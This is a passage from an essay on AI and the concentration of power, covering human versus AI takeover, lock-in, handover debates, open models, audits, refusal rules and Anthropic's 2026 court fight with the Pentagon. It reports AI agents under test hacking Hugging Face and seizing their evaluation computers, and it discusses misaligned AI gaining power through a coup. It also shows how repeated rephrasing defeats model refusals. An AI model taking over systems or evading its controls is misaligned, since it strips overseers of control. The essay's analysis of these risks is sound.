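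But evolved feelings include hatred, and a ruler who loves his own people may want to hurt another. Rule by a few humans would therefore probably be better than rule by an indifferent AI in many possible futures, and worse than extinction in a few. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst futures may side with Davidson for that reason alone, even if a typical human ruler would be better than a typical AI.

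When Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was cross-posted to LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The commenter also noticed that readers were taking "might be worse" to mean "will be worse in expectation". The title makes only the weaker claim, which is hard to deny. Davidson leans towards the stronger one, but that view depends on how decent an AI system would still be after defying its makers, and nobody has observed such a system in power.

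### Lock-in and the return of power

A bad ruler does less harm if people can eventually get rid of him. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in November 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in June 1977. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990, partly because other commanders would not help him ignore the result.

Lock-in means that others can no longer change one group's power or values. Death, war, revolt and disloyal generals have all prevented it. AI could weaken each of these obstacles. Better medicine might keep a ruler alive for much longer, and machines that are statically aligned with him, meaning that they keep to his original goals, might carry out his instructions after his death. If he ruled the whole world, no foreign army could remove him. Pinochet's colleagues refused to obey him, but machines would have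 no reason to refuse a ruler unless somebody had given them one.

A regime with a 2% chance of ending in any given year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced that yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting that long.

The comparison changes if broad control can return after a period of narrow control. With the original values, if the chance of this were one in three and the harm done in the meantime were small, narrow control would be worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−0.5) = 0. It would then be no worse than AI control, and controllable AI would be better for any q below 1.

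This assumes that AI would never give power back. An AI could do so if its goals included human self-government, but a system that took power by resisting correction would probably keep resisting it. It also wouldn't age, and it could copy its goals exactly into its successors. A human ruler might change his mind or have a successor who disagrees with him. The chance that either would lead him or his successor to give power back is slim, and it is slimmer if he can choose his successor's values as carefully as a developer chooses a model's.

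Broad control can cause lock-in too. A majority might write its moral opinions into machines that no later majority could reprogram.

### Fewer rulers, fewer moral outlooks

When only a few people hold power, their decisions reflect a narrow range of moral outlooks. That matters if today's common opinions are badly mistaken, as common opinions about slavery once were. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has noticed the mistake. Its members can also argue with one another, while a lone dictator may hear only from people and machines that depend on him.

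A larger group can also make bargains that a small one can't. Suppose that each powerholder mainly wants to spend resources on a private project, but gets a thousandth as much satisfaction from each unit that anyone spends on a goal they all share, such as preserving wild animals. If 300 people each give one unit to the shared goal, each loses 1 and gains 0.3, so they will not agree. If 10,000 equally selfish people do the same, each loses 1 and gains 10, so the bargain is worthwhile.

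Diversity also has costs. More people with different aims may find it harder to agree and easier to fight, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would champion an important moral truth that the others had missed, and that one in a million would wreck the world if given independent power over advanced machines. For people chosen at random, the chances are:

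| Powerholders | At least one champion | No destroyer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | nearly 100% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 3% | nearly 100% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 37% |

On these assumptions, a group of about 100,000 does far better than a committee of 300 and also better than a million people. But the rates are guesses, and a real committee would do worse than the table shows, because people who seize power together tend to have similar opinions. If 300 officials of one party think alike, they may add little more diversity than one of them would.

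The downside at the bottom of the table comes from giving each person independent power, which broad control does not require. A voter who wants to destroy the world has one vote out of millions and cannot order the machines to do it. People who champion a cause also don't need to hold power themselves if they can persuade those who do. The twelve men who founded the committee against the British slave trade in 1787 held no high office, but they could publish and petition Parliament. A locked-in elite could block that kind of persuasion.

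AI control might mean even less diversity than control by a few humans if copies of a single model ran everything. But developers could train that model to take every known moral tradition seriously, which few human rulers have done. Whether it kept an open mind would again depend on its values.

### How a coup could help the machines

A human coup might turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would need AI systems that would deceive officials, break the law and use force against people who resisted. They would have to remove safeguards against such behaviour and probably could not let outside experts test the systems. If the systems secretly had goals of their own, they would control the weapons and ministries by the end of the coup, and only a few people would be in a position to notice.

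Christiano's account of an incident in 2026 suggests how this might happen. A large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up taking over the computers that ran their evaluation. He thinks events went nearly the way an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Plotters would have to train their systems to treat at least some humans as obstacles, and to help take over a country.

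Someone planning a coup would have a strong motive to check that his AI systems obeyed him, and a ruler without rivals could develop new ones slowly. But he might have to rely on AI to do the checking. If human coups often led to control by AI, preventing them would also help prevent AI takeovers.

### The dispute over handover

AI systems could also gain power through a handover, in which humans deliberately transfer major decisions to them. In late 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone wanted this. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people inside Anthropic commonly held the view that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people would,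 and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The article also mentioned an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, and that the reply to them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He added that his warnings about AI companies seizing power also covered a company that seized power and gave it to an AI.

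Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often favours letting AI do more. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two increasingly difficult to separate. Some of Amodei's own remarks show the difficulty. Mills recalls that Amodei told the New York Times in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, which could mean little more than safer cars. But in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He presented this economy as one possibility and said that its method of distribution could derive from human values.

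Axios reported in a follow-up, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), that people familiar with discussions at Anthropic still described the belief as common. This does not contradict Amodei's denial, since employees may disagree with him. Mowshowitz judged the denial consistent with everything he could find in Amodei's public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. He also cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. That figure is one observer's impression, and nobody appears to have surveyed Anthropic's employees.

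Other prominent people in the field rejected handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, the head of alignment research at Anthropic, disavowed the idea too. Leike does want to delegate alignment research, however. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes his hope for a model "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. That is a narrower proposal than letting AI govern, although people who could not check the research would depend on it heavily.

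According to Mowshowitz's summary, the computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants humans to stay in control. He would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. Barak does not think the present course will achieve this. It would probably require limiting the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to do that.

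OpenAI's Sam Altman had already named two ways that AI could go very badly, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in one person or company. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

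Public statements like these are weak evidence of what companies will do. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different, and the rivals had a commercial reason to present Anthropic as the company that wanted machines in charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that competition could push human managers to give up control to AI even if every chief executive opposed it. He makes this argument in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives his personal views, and Kulveit and colleagues make a similar one in their account of gradual disempowerment. Ball thinks such a handover could leave a few people with extraordinary power or leave everyone equally powerless.

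### Who chooses the machine's values

Handover appeals to some people partly because it seems to remove the elite. If a superintelligent system took no orders from its owner, the owner could not use it to dominate anyone. The system might treat rich and poor people alike, since it would have no relatives to favour and no need to bribe supporters. Someone who thinks human control will inevitably become control by a few people, and who fears those people more than a carefully trained machine, could therefore choose handover for the sake of equality.

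Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) defends a more limited version of this idea. It argues that developers should train AI to behave ethically, so that governments cannot use it to spy on citizens or kill innocent people. The model for this is encryption, which protects private messages even if officials break their promises. AI with firm principles might also replace some of the restraint that soldiers and police now provide when they refuse orders.

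Mowshowitz reaches a related conclusion by elimination, though he is not enthusiastic about handing control to AI. As far as he can tell, every plan for superintelligence that does not put AI in charge either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligence. If he is right, broad control of superintelligence, the hopeful outcome in the formula, may not be achievable, and making AI controllable would be much less valuable than it looks.

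The main objection to handing control to AI as an escape from elite rule is that somebody has to choose the AI's values first. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small example. Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Department of Defense promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home. A defence official, Emil Michael, complained of depending on a supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Many people will prefer Anthropic's position on surveillance to the Pentagon's, but they did not elect the company, and another supplier might have worse preferences. C. S. Lewis's Conditioners had the same kind of power. If they retired and left their machines in charge, everyone would still live by the standards they had picked.

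Public consultation is one possible answer. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that sets out the values Claude should have. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* dismisses this as little more than market research, because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. It adds that the companies ask people how to adjust the machine but not whether anyone should build it. The criticism is harsh, since Anthropic didn't have to consult anyone, but it is correct that the company made the final decision.

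Amodei appears to see the problem. He said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (November 2025) that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. He later suggested, in a remark quoted by Obsolete, that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, though not yet, because legislation is so slow. He also told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments.

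Even a perfectly fair choice of values would answer only part of the objection. If the public wrote the machine's constitution and could amend it later, this would still be broad human control, with the machine acting as a very capable civil service. If nobody could amend it, Teslo's objection about later generations would apply, and a republican would add that people were subject to a power they could not control.

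## Spreading control and making controllers answerable

Two remedies could avoid both a committee and a machine that nobody can overrule. One is to give many more people control of powerful AI, so that no small group has power over the rest. This would make the second premise of the argument about the elite false. The other is to leave control with a few people but bind them with rules that they can't break or rewrite on their own, which would make the fourth premise false.

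### The case for open models

Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued for wide access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to proposals that governments license the developers of the largest models and restrict access to the parameters. If such models were as powerful as the proposals assumed, Howard thought, the few people with full access would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, and the people who most wanted power would try hardest to join them. He also thought nobody could make a general-purpose model safe in advance, any more than a manufacturer could build a computer that could not be used for fraud. He wanted the law to deal with harmful uses, and he expected most people to use AI to protect themselves and their societies.

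Howard's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict dangerous models, because the more dangerous a model is, the more power it gives to the people who keep access to it. Open models also make their users more independent. A newspaper that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it after offending the developer, whereas it could lose access to a rented closed model overnight.

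Having an open-weight model doesn't give people a say in how companies build models. Anyone who downloads one can retrain their own copy, but this doesn't change the version that banks, ministries and armies use. Outsiders can't choose the training data for the developer's next model or make the developer release that model. Good open models, a few months behind the best closed ones, exist because a handful of companies choose to release them. Those companies can stop releasing them.

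### Joy's fear of individuals

Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials, secret information and, usually, large facilities, so very few people could do it. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove these obstacles, because knowledge alone would be enough to make something destructive that could then copy itself. He said we are lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski warned that a tiny elite would control the machines, but his own case shows why giving everyone control might also be a bad idea.

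Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States decided to abandon in 1969, before they were banned internationally. He wanted inspections to check that nobody was cheating, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest programme in history to make them, which weakens the ban as a precedent for relinquishment. Giving up a technology would also need inspectors who could enter any laboratory, and somebody would have to control the inspectors. A ban on technology that individuals could misuse may therefore concentrate power in whoever enforces it.

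The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the twentieth century that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. Governments could not have banned the materials, and among billions of people a few would have set off explosions.

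The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as a catastrophe at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

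One possible protection against a black ball is extremely effective policing. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and a computer checking the recordings for signs that the wearer is building a weapon. He recognizes that a tyrant could misuse such a system and does not recommend building it now. But a state that could stop any lone terrorist could also stop any dissident, so this protection might create something close to the world that Kaczynski feared.

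Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball of this kind. The hypothesis is hard to test, because a long run of white and grey balls shows only that black ones are not very common. The possibility is a reason to keep ready some means of restricting a technology, but a weak reason to set up permanent surveillance against a weapon that nobody has discovered.

### Few controllers or many

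Spreading control of a technology makes conquest harder, because anyone who wants to rule has to overcome everybody else with similar power. But it also raises the risk of destruction, because someone who only wants to destroy may need no help.

Suppose each controller of a very powerful AI system has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power, but can succeed only if more than half of the controllers want the same thing. Each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to cause a catastrophe, which any controller can attempt alone. The last column of the table shows what would happen if defences stopped 99.9% of attempts.

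| Controllers | Seizure of power | Catastrophe without defences | Catastrophe with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | almost 0% | nearly 100% | 1% |

Without defences, about a dozen controllers would be safest. With defences, a thousand would be about as safe as a dozen, and even 100,000 would be safer than one or three. The severity of the dilemma therefore depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend.

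Treating the controllers' intentions as independent makes small groups look better in the table than they are. If eleven chief executives live in the same country and the same president can threaten them all, they may behave more like two or three independent controllers.

The dilemma is also less severe if developers can withhold a dangerous capability and share the rest. OpenAI tried this by selling a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, but developers may be able to leave out the dangerous knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of small open-weight models. This did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the missing material remained hard to teach them even with extensive further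 training on it. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example by a search engine.

Some restrictions apply outside the model. A person who wants to make a virus needs DNA as well as advice, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Separating harmful uses from legitimate ones works less well in computer security, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in.

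If a developer can't separate the capability, it can at least give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to use its Mythos model for defensive computer security work, and it briefed government officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company. This may well have made many systems safer, but one company decided who counted as a defender.

### Defensive acceleration

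In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed making defence easier as a general strategy. He called it d/acc, where the d can stand for "defensive", "decentralised" or "democratic". Mountains helped the Swiss govern themselves for centuries by making their country hard to conquer, and Buterin wants technologies that have the same effect everywhere. His examples include air filters and faster vaccines against engineered diseases, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true without relying on a central authority.

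Buterin shares Howard's fear of monopoly. In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. The group varied, and included companies, governments and international bodies. A majority chose delay every time. His followers probably distrust central authority more than most people do, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that many technology enthusiasts would accept some delay to avoid control by an elite.

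The strategy may be too slow, because new vaccines and secure software take years to spread and superintelligence might arrive first. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin therefore added two measures in case progress became too fast. He would first make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

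He suggests a mechanism for this pause that would be hard to use for domination. Each industrial-scale AI chip would stop working unless it received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A signature would authorise either every chip in the world or none, so the three bodies could not switch off a rival's machines and leave their own running.

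This is one of the few proposals that limit AI without giving anybody exclusive use of it. Any one of the three bodies could still halt much of the world's computing, which would be an effective threat once hospitals and power grids depended on that computing. A country that made its own chips could leave out the lock, so without a worldwide agreement, this remedy for concentrated control would depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated.

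### Dividing power among the few

If a small number of people will hold control for some time anyway, the rules that bind them matter more. A rule does little to restrain someone who can change it or who is the only person able to enforce it. The main proposals differ a good deal on both points:

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying military AI from several suppliers | Officials in charge of procurement | The same officials and their superiors |
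| State law on audits | State officials and courts | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| White House accord | No court | The president and the companies |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | Courts, if the supplier learns of a breach | The supplier and the customer together |
| Refusals trained into a model | Nobody has to, if the training works | The developer |

Davidson and colleagues propose dividing power over AI so that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and divide control of it among several people. Developers would share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small circle had exclusive access. They would also protect their models against tampering by their own senior executives, who in most companies can overrule the security staff. Davidson and colleagues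 advise against merging the leading AI projects into a single national one unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

Using several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's robots could carry one out. Suppose that three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, and that each company has a 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. If a coup requires two thirds of the robots, the chance that at least two companies are compromised is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. But small forces have carried out coups when nobody else intervened. If a third of the robots is enough, having three suppliers raises the risk to about 14%, because any one of them could be compromised. To prevent this, the remaining robots must be ready to oppose an illegal order, and somebody must have settled in advance who can order them to do so.

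Buying robots from several suppliers doesn't protect anyone from a commander whom all the robots obey. Only a rule about command can do that. One possible rule would require a second official, whom the president can't dismiss, to approve any use of military AI inside the country.

Competition between companies has a similar limit. It makes it harder for one company to dominate the others, but easier for a government to find a company that will do what it wants. A developer that refuses to help with surveillance may lose the contract to a competitor within days.

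Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards while seizing power. They think the safeguards would still help, because no single person could remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service, and removing the others would attract attention. They also argue that even powerful people have a reason to agree to the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in power. This is plausible for rivals with roughly equal prospects, but a president who already commands the army, or a company that expects to be first, has less reason to agree.

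### Audits and the White House accord

A law can require audits of AI developers that have not agreed to them. Illinois enacted a law in 2026 on outside audits of advanced AI developers, two years after the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits there. An audit makes it harder for executives to hide what they have built. To find a secret loyalty, however, auditors need to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Audits also need to be frequent, because a company that trains a new model every few months could train several between annual audits.

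It matters who pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, roughly half of it for work other than auditing, and it did not stop the fraud that ruined them both. In 2002 Congress set up a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditing may need a similar body, preferably before a similar scandal occurs.

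A company can't repeal an Illinois law, but Congress can override it. President Trump can't override it by decree, though in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state also has little power over the federal government, so a state audit law protects better against a company than against a president.

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A public promise gives journalists and employees a standard to hold the companies to, and it may make later laws easier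 to pass because the companies have already accepted the principle.

The accord has a serious weakness as a check on an elite, though, because Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it. An overseer appointed by the president offers no protection against a president and an AI company acting together, which nonplus considered one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

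### AI that refuses to help

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to take part in coups. The idea appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and tells it to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". This applies even when the request comes from Anthropic.

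OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, rules out using them for "persecution or mass surveillance" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". These prohibitions would cover much of what a would-be autocrat might ask a model to do.

A refusal rule has to work even when the model can't tell who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Under this approach, Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use its help to do harm. This is sensible for requests about weapons, but a coup may consist of requests that could each have an ordinary explanation. A president's office might ask for a list of disloyal officials, a plan to protect ministries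 from rioters and a legal argument for delaying an election.

Suppose a coup needs help with 20 tasks and the model refuses each of them half the time. If the plotters can ask only once for each task, their chance of completing all 20 is about one in a million. If they can ask ten times for each, perhaps with different wording, it rises to about 98%. Refusals are therefore much more useful if someone other than the plotters notices them. A soldier who refuses an order may also warn his friends, but if only the plotters see the model's refusal, they can just rephrase the request.

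An even larger problem is that the developer writes the rule. The soldier's conscience came from parents, teachers and a religion or a country, and his general can't rewrite it before giving the order. Anthropic's leaders could retrain Claude without the rule before asking it to help with an illegitimate plan. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri objects more broadly that people in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values, and publishing those values does not make the team accountable to anyone. It is also unclear how the document can be changed, a question that *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists as unsettled.

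The rule doesn't cover every model either. Abiri points out that the constitution applies to Anthropic's general models, and that the company told Time magazine it would not necessarily use the constitution to train models for the American military. The comparison with a soldier may therefore not apply to those military models.

The rule is still worth keeping, but these are reasons to take it out of the developer's sole control. A law could require every model that a government buys to refuse certain orders, and outside auditors could test whether it does. Changing the rule would then take a public vote in a legislature. But operators can't fully direct a model that refuses some orders. If the model misjudges legitimacy, it might obstruct a lawful government in an emergency. The refusals should therefore be few and clear, and the model should do no more than decline to help.

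### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested several of these safeguards. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agreed on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

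In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" and gave them three days to agree. If they didn't, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

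Anthropic saw its two limits as a check on uses for which neither the technology nor the law was ready. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records of where people go and what they read, and AI could combine them into a profile of every citizen. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, and government lawyers would be the first to decide what the law allowed, often in secret.

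The administration saw a private company trying to overrule an elected government. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to WFMD, a radio station in Maryland, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would decide the borderline cases. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. If other suppliers set their own terms too, the armed forces might have to follow a different private policy for each one.

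Both sides had a point, but the administration exaggerated when it accused Anthropic of seizing a veto over military operations. A company that refuses to sell on certain terms does not stop the government from buying elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's limits were also purely contractual. The company could not see how the department used Claude, or alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Abiri recounts that American forces kept using Claude to identify targets in Iran after the ban because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

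A supplier's refusal would matter much more if no rival had a comparable model, because the company could then decide what an elected government was able to do. A second supplier or a law on permitted uses would remedy that, and neither requires punishing the company for refusing.

### What the courts decided

The administration did much more than end the contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California objected to those further measures. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The ruling left the department free to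 choose another supplier, as Lin (2026) had made clear in a preliminary order in March.

In a second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation of Anthropic under another statute, by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the second statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The judges also concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

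ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it from performing certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse work that officials considered authorised. One piece of evidence was that a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix.

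On this reasoning, a model that can refuse orders is useful against a coup but is a risk to its customer for the same reason. A government may then prefer suppliers whose models never refuse, and companies that want its business will have a reason to build them. The department had reason to worry, since a system that stops working in battle can get people killed. But armies manage with human soldiers who have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, so a model does not need to obey every order to be useful to them.

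The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

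So far the courts have been the most effective check in this dispute, because they could restrain the president when the company and its contract could not. But they were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether an army should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Abiri argues that such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a hearing in Lin's court, reports that a defence bill in Congress would stop officials from designating American companies as supply chain risks for declining contract terms. The bill would protect suppliers that refuse, but it would leave the choice of limits to them.

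### What public participation has changed

Developers could ask the public to help write the rules for AI systems. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, American participants proposed rules for how an AI system should behave and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

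Abiri reports that the two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and reasoning. This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, though it covers only one small model and one country.

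Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment or incorporate any of its lessons. The experiment did have a modest effect on earlier products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. Well-meaning controllers can use such exercises to learn what people want, but the exercises put no pressure on those who don't care.

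Taiwan has gone further by connecting public deliberation to legislation. In 2024 its digital ministry invited a random sample of citizens to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. About 450 of them met online in small groups and supported measures such as making platforms responsible for losses from fraudulent advertisements they failed to check. Within months, parliament passed a law against online fraud that gave platforms new duties. The participants could not bind anyone themselves, but legislators took up their ideas in a law that the platforms could not repeal.
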